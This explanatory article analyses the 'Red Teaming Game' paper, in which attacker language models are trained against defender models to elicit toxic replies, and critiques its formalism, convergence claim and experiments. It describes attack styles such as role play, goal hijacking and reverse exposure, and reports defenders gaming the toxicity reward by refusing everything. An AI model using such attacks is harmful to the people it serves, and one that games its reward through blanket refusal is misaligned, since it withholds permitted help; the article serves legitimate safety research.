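# The Red Teaming Game: a game-theoretic framework for multi-turn red-teaming of language models

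## What is the Red Teaming Game, and how does it turn a conversation into a game?

The Red Teaming Game (RTG) is a mathematical model of a conversation between two language models. One, the red team, writes prompts meant to draw harmful text out of the other, the blue team, which has to answer safely. A third model, trained to recognise harmful text, scores each reply, and the score determines how much the red team gains and the blue team loses. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced RTG in *Red Teaming Game*, along with a training procedure called the Gamified Red-teaming Solver (GRTS). GRTS trains many versions of both sides against each other to look for a balance where neither side could do better by changing alone.

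### Red-teaming with people and with single attackers

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before others do. According to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), the practice began in the 1960s with Cold War simulations that the US military ran to anticipate Soviet threats. It later spread to computer security, airport security and machine learning.

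In early red-teaming of language models, researchers hired annotators to write provocative prompts, or wrote templates that produced such prompts in bulk. Ma and colleagues object that this is expensive, can traumatise the annotators, and finds only the failures somebody thought to look for. Most of this red-teaming also stopped after one prompt and one answer, whereas a determined user can keep going.

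In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used a language model as the attacker. It wrote test questions, the target model answered them, and a classifier judged whether the answers were offensive. In one variant, they trained the question-writer with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it when the target answered offensively and so made it more likely to write similar questions. Ma and colleagues object that only the attacker learns, and that the classifier's yes-or-no judgment is a coarse guide for improving the target. They find the opposite fault in Constitutional AI, a method in which a model revises its own answers according to a written set of principles, because the defender improves against a fixed set of prompts and no attacker adapts to it.

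Another weakness of training a single attacker is mode collapse, in which the attacker's output narrows to a few patterns. Once a line of attack earns rewards, training makes it more frequent, and the attacker tries other lines less often. In an example from the last version of the paper, 54.7% of one attacker's prompts were about stealing and 23.1% were about killing. These figures describe only one attacker, and the caption does not identify its training run, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is. A developer who repairs a chatbot against such an attacker learns very little about the chatbot's weaknesses on subjects the attacker rarely raises.

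### The paper and its versions

Chengdong Ma and Ziran Yang contributed equally to the paper, and Yaodong Yang is the corresponding author. The paper lists seven authors under its original title, six at Peking University and one at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. They posted five versions on the preprint server arXiv, the first on 30 September 2023 and the fifth on 28 July 2024 with a new title, *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*.

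The new title fits a change of emphasis. At first the authors presented RTG mainly as a rigorous description of a task that others had approached by rule of thumb, and they left the game's geometric structure to future work. In the last version they address that structure and identify the variety of attacks as the key difficulty. They also changed their term for one prompt and its reply from "turn" to "round". The formulation changed little, apart from the number of attackers.

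### Best responses and equilibria

A children's game illustrates two terms from game theory. One child hides a coin in her left or right hand, and another guesses which. If he guesses correctly, she gives him a sweet. Otherwise, he gives her one. This is a zero-sum game because one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do, and it may include chance, such as hiding the coin in the left hand with 70% probability.

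Suppose the hider follows that policy. The guesser's best response, the policy that scores highest against this opponent, is to say "left" every time, which gains him an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 sweets a go. But then the hider can move the coin to her right hand and win every go, until he changes too. They stop switching only when both choose left and right with equal odds, because then neither can gain by changing alone. A pair of policies with this property is called a Nash equilibrium.

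In an approximate equilibrium, neither player can gain more than a small amount, written ε, by changing strategy alone. Suppose the hider uses her left hand 55% of the time and the guesser still guesses evenly. He could gain an average of 0.1 sweets per round by always saying "left", while she could gain nothing by changing her strategy. Their strategies therefore form an approximate equilibrium with ε = 0.1.

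Training one attacker against a fixed target amounts to looking for a best response, which may do very well against that target and badly against the next one. Ma and colleagues therefore aim for an equilibrium instead. This gives the blue team a kind of worst-case assurance, because at an equilibrium the red team can't raise its average result by more than ε by switching to any other policy available to it.

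### Two levels: tokens and sentences

To apply these ideas to a conversation, the paper defines a move at two levels, one nested inside the other.

At the lower level a move is a token, a word or a piece of a word. A language model writes a sentence one token at a time, and Ma and colleagues describe this as a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions in which what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken. The state is the string of tokens so far. The action is the next token, out of the model's vocabulary. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, a formality here, since adding a given token to a given string produces only one new string. Each token earns a reward r, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later tokens count for less. A token-level policy assigns a probability to every possible next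 token, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

up to the end of the sentence.

At the upper level, a move is a whole sentence. The red team writes one, the blue team answers with one, and they repeat this for a fixed number of rounds, p. Formally, this is an extensive-form game, which can be pictured as a tree. Each point in the tree is the conversation so far, each branch from it is a possible next sentence, and the tree ends after the blue team's last reply. A sentence-level policy assigns probabilities to the possible next sentences, given the conversation so far. Any language model is already such a policy, because the probability it gives a sentence is the product of the probabilities it gives each token in turn.

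A single move has about 10⁹⁴ options with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and sentences of 20 tokens, so the full game tree is too large to draw. GRTS therefore works with a much smaller table, whose rows and columns are whole trained models.

The experiments also differ from the tree at its root, because the first prompt comes from a fixed collection that people wrote and labelled. Each conversation lasts three rounds, and the red team writes its own prompts starting in the second.

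### Who wins a conversation

The payoff depends only on the blue team's reply. If the reply is neutral, both teams get 0. If it is toxic, the red team gets a positive amount c and the blue team gets −c, with a larger c for a more toxic reply. If it is non-toxic, the blue team gets a positive amount d and the red team gets −d, with a larger d for a safer reply. In the experiments, a single toxicity score sets these payoffs. It is positive for harmful replies and negative for safe ones. In each round, the red team gets the score and the blue team gets its negative.

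Each side's utility, its result for the whole conversation, is the sum over the rounds:

U(red) = P₁(red) + P₂(red) + … + Pₚ(red)

and likewise for blue, with U(red) + U(blue) = 0. Two invented conversations of three rounds show the rule at work. The last column counts replies with a score above zero; the share of such replies is the attack success rate, the more usual measure in red-teaming.

| Conversation | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Red total | Blue total | Harmful replies |
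|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +2 | +4 | +3 | −3 | 2 of 3 |
| B | −10 | +2 | −10 | −18 | +18 | 1 of 3 |

The red team wins conversation A. The blue team wins conversation B by a wide margin although one attack succeeded, because two very safe replies outweigh a mildly harmful one. The blue team can even win when most of its replies are harmful, as with scores of +1, +1 and −3, which sum to −1. Adding up the scores is probably fair for general rudeness, but a single reply with instructions that somebody could use to hurt people does damage that refusals in other rounds don't undo.

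Unlike the Red Teaming Game, which adds up scores across rounds, the later *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses a game with one prompt, one reply and one shared reward between −1 and 1. Any unsafe reply gets −1, and there are no other rounds to offset it.

The payoff rule also has no term for helpfulness. Ma and colleagues describe the blue team's task as being both helpful and harmless, but a useful answer and an evasive one get the same payoff if their toxicity scores are equal. They report that the blue team consistently got higher rewards during training by opening with "As an AI Language Model" and then refusing to answer.

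The outcome of the game therefore depends on the scoring model, a language model of about three billion parameters with an added layer that outputs the score. The researchers trained it on human judgements of which replies are safer, so this part of the game also relies on human labels, although the abstract describes a framework "without manual annotation". They acknowledge that such a score can be far off. When they asked three chatbots for news headlines about Donald Trump, their model scored the replies at 15, 7 and 12, all harmful by its scale, while Perspective API, a widely used detector of abusive text, flagged none of them. Under RTG's rules, getting political headlines like these from a chatbot would count as a success for the red team.

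### Where the two levels fail to meet

The formalism's token rewards are inconsistent with its sentence payoffs. Ma and colleagues define the reward for each token as a number between 0 and 1, and the payoff of a sentence as the sum of its token rewards, so every payoff must be positive. But their payoff rule gives both sides zero after a neutral reply, and gives one side a negative payoff after any other reply.

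A second difficulty is that the red team's token rewards are defined to depend only on its own sentence, while its payoff depends on the blue team's reply, which does not yet exist when the red team writes its last token. The discount factor is a smaller mismatch, since it appears in the quantity that the token-level policy maximises but not in the payoff.

One can easily fix this error by letting rewards take any value, setting them to zero for every token but the last, and assigning the toxicity score once the reply is complete. This is close to the setup in the experiments, where the scoring model gives one score per round. The error weakens the claim to a rigorous mathematical model more than it affects the training.

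### The equilibrium condition

Write u(r, b) for the red team's average total when the red team uses policy r and the blue team uses policy b. The blue team's average total is then −u(r, b). A pair of policies r₀ and b₀ is an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium if

u(r′, b₀) ≤ u(r₀, b₀) + ε for every other red policy r′, and

u(r₀, b′) ≥ u(r₀, b₀) − ε for every other blue policy b′.

The first line means that the red team cannot gain more than ε by switching, and the second means that the blue team cannot lower the red team's total by more than ε. The paper does not specify whose utility appears in its inequalities. They are correct as printed only for the blue team's utility, so the signs are reversed here for the red team's. Both lines concern average totals over whole conversations, so individual replies can still be harmful at an equilibrium.

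In the coin game the guesser cannot see the coin, but in a conversation the blue team reads each prompt before it replies. A classical theorem guarantees that a finite game in which both sides see every earlier move has an equilibrium where neither side randomizes, and one can in principle find it by working backwards from the last round. Under RTG's payoff rule, that equilibrium may be trivial. If one stock refusal scored as low as any possible reply, whatever the prompt, then a blue team that always refused would be playing perfectly, and the red team's choice of words would make no difference. The refusals seen in training look like a step toward that strategy.

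Chance matters again when each side must pick a whole trained model before the conversation starts, without knowing the other side's choice. This is like hiding a coin, and it is the game GRTS solves.

The earlier versions define the red team as several attackers with identical interests who together face one blue team. But Ma and colleagues wrote early on that they would mainly discuss a single attacker, the experiments mainly use one, and the last version has only two players. The theory is simpler with a single attacker. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, every exact equilibrium gives the same average result, so none is better than another, although Ma and colleagues wrote in the early versions that they wanted "to find a better equilibrium". With several attackers who make their random choices independently, some equilibria can be better for the red team than others.

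## How does the solver look for an equilibrium, and what does its guarantee cover?

Counterfactual regret minimization, a standard way to solve a game tree, repeatedly visits the tree's decision points and shifts probability towards moves that would have done better. Ma and colleagues rule it out for conversations because it would have to search the whole vocabulary at every step of every sentence. In a three-round conversation, the two models write five sentences after the opening prompt. With 10⁹⁴ options for each sentence, about 10⁴⁷⁰ different conversations can follow one prompt.

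### From a tree to a table

GRTS instead uses a table of trained models, an approach based on Double Oracle, an algorithm that McMahan and colleagues published in 2003 for games with too many strategies to list. Double Oracle keeps a short list of strategies for each side and finds the equilibrium of the small game limited to those strategies. Each side then searches the full game for a best response to the other's equilibrium strategy and adds it to its list. When neither side can find an improvement, the equilibrium of the small game is also an equilibrium of the full game.

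If Double Oracle starts rock-paper-scissors with only rock on both players' lists, both add paper, the best response to rock. When the choice is between rock and paper, both should play paper, so both add scissors. With all three moves listed, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and the search ends. Double Oracle had to list every move here, which is its worst case, as Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. In a finite game, it always reaches an equilibrium eventually. But according to a survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Policy Space Response Oracles*, Zhang and Sandholm proved in 2024 that it can need exponentially many iterations in extensive-form games, the class RTG belongs to.

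Lanctot's team at DeepMind extended Double Oracle into Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), in which each move is a whole policy, such as a neural network. PSRO uses reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response and simulated play to estimate the payoffs. The table of average payoffs is called the meta-game, and the probabilities with which a side chooses among its policies are called its meta-strategy. While one policy learns, its opponents stay frozen, so its environment is fixed and ordinary reinforcement learning applies. Methods of this family have done very well at StarCraft and at a variant of the board game Stratego.

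### One iteration of GRTS

Ma and colleagues took their PSRO code from OpenSpiel, an open-source library for research on games, and replaced the game-playing agents with language models.

1. Each side starts with one model. Red's has had extra training on hostile dialogues, and blue's is an ordinary instruction-following model.
2. For each training conversation, GRTS draws a blue model from the blue meta-strategy and pairs it with a new red model for three rounds.
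3. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, adjusts the new red model so that prompts which drew toxic replies become more likely. This takes about 20,000 conversations.
4. The new red model joins the red population. GRTS trains a new blue model in the same way, against the red population.
5. The new models play the old ones, and their average totals fill the gaps in the table.
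6. A solver computes new meta-strategies from the table, and the next iteration begins.

Every new attacker starts from the same initial red model rather than from its predecessor. The paper's first version uses 15 iterations, after which each side has 16 models and the table has 256 entries.

### Exploitability, inside and outside the table

An invented table with two models a side shows what the solver does. The entries are red's average totals.

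| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 4 | −2 |
| R2 | −1 | 3 |

Suppose red plays R1 with probability 0.4 and R2 otherwise. Red averages 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × (−1) = 1 against B1 and 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 3 = 1 against B2, so blue's choice makes no difference. If blue plays B1 half the time, R1 and R2 also both average 1. Neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, so this is an equilibrium of the table, and its value to red is 1.

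Now PPO produces a third attacker, R3, that scores 3 against both defenders. By switching to R3, red would go from 1 to 3, a gain of 2. Exploitability is the sum of what the two sides could gain in this way. If red's meta-strategy is ρ and blue's is β, it equals

[max over r of u(r, β) − u(ρ, β)] + [u(ρ, β) − min over b of u(ρ, b)].

If blue cannot improve by changing its strategy, exploitability here is 2 + 0 = 2. Exploitability is zero at an exact equilibrium, and a pair of strategies with exploitability 2 is an approximate equilibrium with ε at most 2.

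Once R3 is in the table, red's equilibrium strategy is to play it every time, so the next defender would train against R3 alone. That defender might well be unable to defend against R1. Lanctot's team guarded against this by giving every model in the population a minimum probability of selection.

Exploitability depends on which alternatives the maximum and the minimum range over. Before R3 existed, exploitability within the table was zero, and only a search outside the table could find the gain of 2. Ma and colleagues apparently did not make such a search when they measured exploitability. In the appendix to the last version of the paper, they describe computing it from the payoff table of existing models, with each side drawing its models with equal probability. In the invented table that gives 0.5, because red averages 1.5 against B1 but only 0.5 against B2, so always playing B2 would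 lower red's average payoff by 0.5. Such a figure measures how far equal mixing falls short of the best model a side already has, and does not account for attackers that nobody has trained yet.

The description is terse, and Ma's team may instead have used each iteration's newly trained models as the best responses. Even then, the measured exploitability would be a lower bound, as Bighashdel and colleagues explain, because a better-trained attacker might gain more. They cite Oliehoek and colleagues, who interpret such results cautiously as "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE", meaning a Nash equilibrium. The fall in exploitability that Ma's team measured is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. PSRO also doesn't guarantee that true exploitability falls steadily, and in the worst case it rises until the last iteration.

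A player trained with PSRO can do much worse against opponents from outside its training population. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, ran standard PSRO on 1,000-throw matches of rock-paper-scissors and tested the result against 43 hand-written programs, most of them from old competitions. The PSRO player lost by an average of 109 points a match, and by 423 against its strongest opponent, whereas random play breaks even on average against any opponent. The researchers treat this test as only an approximate measure of exploitability, because a program outside the 43 could beat the player by more.

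### Strategies that beat each other in a circle

If a single rating captured each attacker's skill, the newest attacker would be the best against every opponent, and GRTS could discard the older ones. Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, call such a game transitive because the payoff is the difference between the two strategies' ratings. In a purely non-transitive game like rock-paper-scissors, each strategy's wins and losses cancel out. Most games have both transitive and non-transitive elements.

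Something similar could happen with chatbots. Suppose a developer trains a model to resist role-play tricks, and it gets worse at handling blunt requests. Attackers go back to blunt requests, the developer trains against those, and the role-play tricks start to work again. A defender trained against both kinds of attacker simultaneously is less likely to fall into this cycle. In their experiments, Ma and colleagues saw models that performed well against a fixed training opponent but immediately lost to others. This is a good reason to train against many opponents, although it shows overspecialisation and not necessarily a cycle.

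In the last version, they go further and say that RTG has the geometry of a spinning top. The image comes from *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020). Height stands for skill, and width for how much strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. Very weak players all lose and near-perfect players hardly differ in style, so the top is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle. To measure the width, the DeepMind researchers compute an equilibrium over a set of strategies, set aside the strategies it uses as one cluster, and repeat with the rest. A large cluster means that many strategies counter one another. They found the shape in nine games. *JiangJun* (2023) reports it for Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, using cluster sizes at each rating level in more than 10,000 recorded games.

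Ma's team instead measured the variance of the payoffs between red and blue models, which rises during training and then falls. A perfectly transitive game, which has no cycles, can produce the same curve. Suppose every payoff is the attacker's rating minus the defender's. If all ratings are near 0 early in training, spread between 0 and 10 midway, and near 10 at the end, the variance rises and then falls.

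Circles almost certainly exist in RTG. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that if each player can pass n bits of information to the other while a win and a loss are both still possible, some 2ⁿ strategies form a circle. A conversation can carry many bits, and the theorem should apply to RTG if each player takes both roles in turn. But the strategies in these huge circles are mostly odd and weak ones that nobody would use on purpose. The important question for red-teaming is how much circularity remains among well-trained models. Payoff variance can't measure this, but cluster sizes could if one paired each attacker with a defender and let the pairs play both roles. Cluster sizes would also help in deciding how large a population to train, because Czarnecki's team showed that the population a simple training method needs depends on them.

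### The diversity bonus

A population helps little if its members all attack in the same way, so GRTS pays new attackers for variety. The best response becomes the policy r that maximises

u(r, β) + τ · D(red population with r added),

where D is a diversity score and τ sets its weight. Ma and colleagues reserve the bonus for the red side. Defence is often the easier job, they observe, and the pull towards refusing is so strong that varied blue replies are hard to encourage.

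In the main text, a higher D means more varied attacks, but the appendix's algorithm for D gives higher scores to more similar attacks. It turns each sentence into a list of counts of its n-grams, which are runs of n words, then takes the cosine between every two lists and averages the cosines to get what it calls "average diversity". The cosine is 1 for identical sentences and 0 for sentences with no n-grams in common. If n is 1, "tell me a story" and "tell me a joke" share three words out of four and get 0.75. With this score, a positive τ would reward attackers for producing similar sentences. A slip in the write-up, such as a missing minus sign, is more likely than a mistake this large in the training, but it is somewhat unclear whether higher reported scores mean more variety or less.

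Even with the sign corrected, the score measures differences in wording, although the paper calls it semantic diversity. "Tell me a story" and "narrate some anecdote" share no words and would count as completely different, so an attacker could earn the bonus by paraphrasing.

More variety doesn't always bring a population closer to equilibrium, either. Perez Nieves and colleagues, who include RTG's corresponding author Yaodong Yang, describe a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move that beats the other three. If an earlier diversity-seeking variant of PSRO starts with any one of the original three moves, it stops without trying the fourth.

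### What Proposition 1 requires

In Proposition 1, Ma and colleagues state that GRTS converges to a Nash equilibrium. They borrow the result from fictitious play, a procedure from 1951 in which each side plays a best response to the average of everything the other side has played so far. In two-player zero-sum games these averages converge to an equilibrium. Leslie and Collins extended the result in 2006 to generalised weakened fictitious play, which tolerates errors:

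new average = (1 − α) × old average + α × (approximate best response + noise).

Perez Nieves and colleagues list the conditions: the step size α must shrink to zero while the sum of all steps stays infinite, the error in the best responses must shrink to zero, and the noise must average out. Ma's team adds the diversity bonus and assumes that D is concave and that τ also shrinks to zero, so the bonus no longer distorts the best response in the limit.

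The proposition as printed omits the condition that the step sizes α must sum to infinity. It only requires α to shrink faster than 1/log t, where t is the iteration number. A step size of 1/t² meets that requirement, but its steps add up to only about 1.64, so the average could stall before it reaches an equilibrium. This is easy to fix by using the usual step size of 1/t.

The paper assumes that the score is concave, but the printed score, an average cosine, is concave only in trivial cases. When each sentence's list of counts is scaled to length 1, the average cosine between two sentences drawn independently from a policy equals the squared length of the policy's average list. That squared length is a convex function of the sentence probabilities, so the corrected score, one minus the average cosine, would meet the assumption.

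The remaining conditions fit the experiments badly. The paper's tables of training settings give no value for τ and no schedule for reducing it. PPO is not guaranteed to find the best response of a language model, and nothing in the procedure makes later searches more accurate than earlier ones, since each new attacker starts from the same model and gets a similar amount of training. PPO also penalizes moving away from the starting model, with a fixed weight of 0.04, so even unlimited training would stop short of the true best response in the toxicity game.

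The theorem holds in the limit and does not bound the distance from equilibrium after 15 iterations. With equal weights, the initial model on each side still makes up a sixteenth of the average at that point.

Fictitious play also matches GRTS only if the meta-strategy gives all models equal weight. The first version of the paper mentions both equal weights and a Nash solver. With a Nash solver, GRTS is closer to Double Oracle, and a different guarantee applies. According to Bighashdel and colleagues, PSRO then converges in a finite game if the search has some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists. This condition is much easier for PPO to meet, and Ma's team might have done better to rely on it. However, this guarantee gives no useful limit on the number of iterations, and a game with 10⁹⁴ possible sentences could need an enormous number.

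### When refusing everything is optimal

Even an exact equilibrium would be based on the toxicity scores, including any errors the scoring model makes. Ma and colleagues ran GRTS with two scoring models, one trained on 300,000 labelled examples and the other on 30,000. The model trained on the smaller set overfitted and gave much larger scores. Training with it was far less stable, and mode collapse was more severe.

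The scores also don't measure helpfulness. If the invented table had another defender, B3, that refused every request and held every attacker to −3, Blue's equilibrium strategy would be to play B3 all the time. All attackers would do equally badly against it, so exploitability would be zero and the game would be solved, even though nobody would want a chatbot that refuses everything.

Ma's team tried to stop the blue models from drifting towards stock refusals by filtering out replies that contained typical refusal words before the scoring model scored them. The filter didn't work because there were too many ways to decline a request without using those words.

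They also describe a remedy from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. During PPO, the blue model gets extra credit for assigning high probability to ordinary text from a separate collection, which should keep it good at following instructions. The listed settings give this pre-training term a weight of 8.

The new term changes the blue team's game. It depends only on the blue model, so one can subtract it from red's payoff without changing what red should do, and the theory of zero-sum games still applies. But the equilibrium now balances low toxicity against fluency in ordinary text, and refusing everything may no longer be optimal. The table still contains only toxicity totals, so exploitability computed from it measures play in the original game, where a blue team that became more helpful but scored slightly higher on toxicity would be playing worse.

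## What did the experiments show about attack strength, safety and diversity?

Ma and colleagues tested GRTS on models that were small even in 2023. Both teams started from StableLM, an open language model with three billion parameters. The red model was then trained further on hostile dialogues, including a collection in which people tried to provoke chatbots into saying offensive things. The toxicity model was the same size and was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a large set of human safety judgements that also supplied 20,000 opening prompts for the training conversations.

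Each conversation lasted three rounds, and both models had to keep their messages between 30 and 50 tokens, or at most about 40 words. That is enough for a refusal but too short for detailed instructions for something dangerous, so a reply counted as harmful here may be only an insult or the beginning of some bad advice. The results date from 2023 and 2024 and can't be used to predict how the chatbots of 2026 would perform, which are far more capable and have had much more safety training.

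### Results inside the game

Over 15 iterations, exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8. Ma's team seems to have computed it from the table of existing models. If so, by the end neither side had a model that did much better than an equal mixture of its whole population.

The attack success rate (ASR) for the human-written opening prompts, meaning the share that drew a harmful reply, fell from 52% to 1%. In the later rounds, where the red team writes the prompts, about 10% of attacks still worked. This gap makes sense because the opening prompts are fixed, while the red team keeps adding attackers trained against recent defenders.

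However, the machine-written prompts were apparently easier to learn to resist than the human-written ones, perhaps because a few frozen attackers produce less varied prompts than many people do. In one iteration that the researchers examined closely in the first version of the paper, the blue model needed about 16,000 prompts to learn to answer the human-written openings safely, but only about 6,000 for the machine-written prompts in the second and third rounds.

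The red team improved as well. Against the original, untrained defender, ASR rose from 40% at the start to 70% with the last attacker.

In one of the paper's sample conversations, the opening prompt asks for help with a story about making drugs. The original blue model complies, the red model moves on to worse requests, and the second and third replies are harmful. The trained blue model refuses the opening prompt. The red model then changes the subject to a book about education, and then to religion, and the blue model replies that it can't write books or hold opinions. Ma and colleagues mark all three attacks as failures. But the last two prompts were hardly attacks, and a user who wanted help with a book on education would have got nothing useful. Some of the fall in ASR may therefore come from red models that drift off topic after a refusal.

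### Training both sides against training one

For comparison, Ma's team trained one attacker against the frozen original defender, and one defender against the frozen initial attacker. Each trained on about 20,000 conversations, as many as a single GRTS model. When models from the two methods then played each other, GRTS won clearly in both roles. Its red team drew replies with an average toxicity of +7.43 from the defender trained alone, and its blue team held the attacker trained alone to −6.90.

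This is good evidence that training against opponents that learn works better than training against one that doesn't, but weaker evidence that keeping a population helps. Neither baseline model had trained against an opponent that had improved, so even a simple form of joint training might have beaten them. Plain self-play, in which the newest attacker trains against the newest defender and older models are dropped, would be a more informative baseline. If GRTS also beat that, the older models in the population would probably be the reason.

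The budgets also differ. Fifteen iterations with 20,000 conversations per side use 600,000 conversations, while the two baselines together use 40,000. With the larger budget, a developer could train fifteen separate attackers against the original defender and keep the best one or use them all.

### Longer conversations and the alignment tax

Safety training usually makes a model somewhat less helpful, a loss known as the alignment tax. Ma and colleagues report that longer training conversations reduce this loss. They first compared training conversations of one, two and three rounds, and extended the range to five in the last version of the paper. To keep the comparison fair, they held the total at about 60,000 rounds, for example 60,000 conversations of one round, 20,000 of three or 12,000 of five.

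The resulting blue models were tested in single-round exchanges. The safety test used 5,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the helpfulness test used ordinary instructions from Alpaca, with a separate model scoring the answers. In the first version's results, more rounds of training made the blue model safer. The safety training still reduced helpfulness somewhat, but the model trained over three rounds remained more helpful than those trained over one or two.

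The researchers explain this result by saying that long exchanges supply high-quality text, which makes up for what the model loses in safety training. That explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because a small model trained to provoke writes half of the text.

The experiment also changes two things at once. The red team writes nothing in the first round, so its share of the prompts grows with the length of the conversation:

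| Rounds per conversation | Conversations | Prompts written by the red team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | none |
| 2 | 30,000 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 15,000 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 12,000 | 4/5 |

With one round there is no red team, and the blue model trains on human-written prompts. A benefit from longer conversations could therefore come from their depth, from the machine-written prompts, or from having fewer human-written prompts, since those might push a model towards refusing. Single-round training on red-team prompts would help to separate these explanations. The later paper *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2026) gives some support to the general idea that joint training need not reduce helpfulness. It reports a defender that became both more helpful and harder to attack.

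### Attacks on larger models

Ma's team tested whether their attackers had learned more than the quirks of one small defender by trying them on eight open models that were not used in training. All eight had gone through safety training, and the smallest had seven billion parameters, more than twice as many as the defender used in training.

The researchers compared the initial red model, an attacker trained alone, and GRTS attackers from iterations 5 and 12. In the third round, the stronger GRTS attacker succeeded 56% of the time against OpenChat, compared with 19% for the attacker trained alone. Against Llama-2-70B, a much larger model from Meta, the rates were 13% and 3%. The attacks therefore carried over to unfamiliar targets, although most still failed against Llama-2-70B.

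The attacker from iteration 5 often did no better than the one trained alone, even though it had trained against several defenders. This makes the success of iteration 12 harder to interpret. Every GRTS attacker starts from scratch, so attackers may differ by luck as well as by the quality of their opponents. The researchers also selected these two from the population, and a randomly chosen attacker might be more like the one from iteration 5. Results for every iteration would show whether the attackers improve steadily.

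This test also used unusual settings. A language model picks each token at random from a list of likely ones, and a number called the temperature determines how strongly the choice is weighted towards the likeliest. The temperature was 1 during training, but the researchers raised the red team's to 3 for the attacks on the open models. At 3, a token that used to be 1,000 times as likely as another is only 10 times as likely. This probably made the prompts more varied, but also stranger. It may have hurt the initial red model most, because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's likeliest tokens even likelier, so a model trained that way still picks them more often at a high temperature.

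Ma and colleagues also conclude that their attackers outperform prompts written by people. However, the human prompts in this comparison open the conversation, while the red team's prompts come in later rounds. By then the target has already answered a hostile prompt, and if it answered badly, the attacker can build on that answer. People would have the same advantage if they could write follow-ups. A fair comparison would let people write the second and third prompts, or let the red team write the first. The test shows only that GRTS's follow-ups beat isolated human prompts.

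### How varied were the attacks?

The best evidence of variety comes from comparing five attackers in the population. Ma's team sorted the attackers' prompts by topic with OpenAI's Moderation API, which rates text for several kinds of harmful content. The table gives the percentage of each attacker's prompts in the four main categories.

| Topic | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 | Attacker 4 | Attacker 5 |
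|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 36.3 | 38.7 | 29.4 | 13.4 | 15.0 |
| Hate | 19.7 | 4.0 | 30.5 | 46.7 | 19.5 |
| Self-harm | 14.5 | 8.7 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 19.6 |
| Violence | 6.2 | 26.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Five other categories | 23.2 | 22.7 | 31.5 | 34.7 | 43.1 |

Nearly half of attacker 4's prompts were about hate, while attacker 2 produced almost none of these and mostly used sexual content and violence. A defender trained against all five attackers faces a wider range of attacks than any one of them produces, which is the main practical argument for using a population of attackers.

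The percentages are less exact than they look. The researchers assigned each prompt to its highest-rated category, however low the rating, and every column adds up to 100%. An innocent question would therefore be counted in one of the harmful categories. Another analysis in the paper lists "harmless" among the topics, so the red team did write innocent questions.

Five attackers trained separately, with no population, might differ just as much, because mode collapse can narrow each one to a different theme, such as theft or insults. The table shows that the attackers in this population were varied, but finding out whether GRTS caused that variety would require comparing them with five trained separately.

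The other analysis used GPT-4 to label prompts from the last iteration, and found 25 topics and six forms of attack. Most prompts asked directly for something unsafe. Others used role play, or "goal hijacking", which tries to make the model abandon its instructions. In "reverse exposure", the attacker asks what to avoid in order to find out what to do. According to the first version of the paper, role play and reverse exposure worked better than direct requests, and the researchers recommend that developers concentrate on them. The count of 25 topics shows little about how evenly the prompts were spread, since a topic with very few prompts counts as much as one with thousands.

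Ma and colleagues also found that the red team tends to stay on topics where its attacks succeed and leave those where they fail. They see this as tactical flexibility, like that of a determined human user, but there may be a simpler explanation. When the blue model answers a harmful question, the red model has something to continue from, whereas a stock refusal gives it almost nothing, so the conversation drifts. The drift from drugs to education and religion in the sample conversation looks more like this than like a tactic. And when the opening prompt is harmless, the red model has to change the subject anyway to get a harmful reply.

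The Red Teaming Game describes some attack styles as new, meaning that they appear in neither the red model's earlier training data nor the opening prompts. Examples include a string of questions about one crime, a question that mixes several offensive subjects, and a plea for help from someone pretending to be a victim. It would be surprising if none of these appeared in the hundreds of thousands of examples the red model had learned from, many of them written by people trying to provoke a chatbot. It is more believable that training made these styles more common without anyone asking for them by name.

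By the paper's n-gram measure, which counts only shared wording, GRTS attackers were more diverse than attackers trained alone. But in an earlier version of the paper, Ma's team wrote that the red team's semantic diversity "decreased to some extent" during training. They attributed the decrease to the context of each conversation, which limits what an attacker can sensibly say next, and added that the attackers were exploring single topics in more depth.

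The two findings are compatible, since GRTS attackers can lose variety during training and still end up more varied than an attacker trained alone. But the decline suggests that the diversity bonus only slowed the loss of variety. Stronger incentives seem possible. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* reports that rewarding attacks for differing from past attempts made them more diverse, with only a marginal loss of effectiveness.

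### The toxicity model as reward and judge

In the last version of the paper, the toxicity model judges every test of safety or attack strength. It also supplied the rewards during training, so both teams had spent thousands of conversations learning what it scores high or low. An attacker may have learned to draw out harmful replies, or just replies that the toxicity model wrongly scores as harmful, and its ASR would look the same either way. The first version describes a larger judge with seven billion parameters, but that judge came from a related project at the same university and may have made some of the same mistakes.

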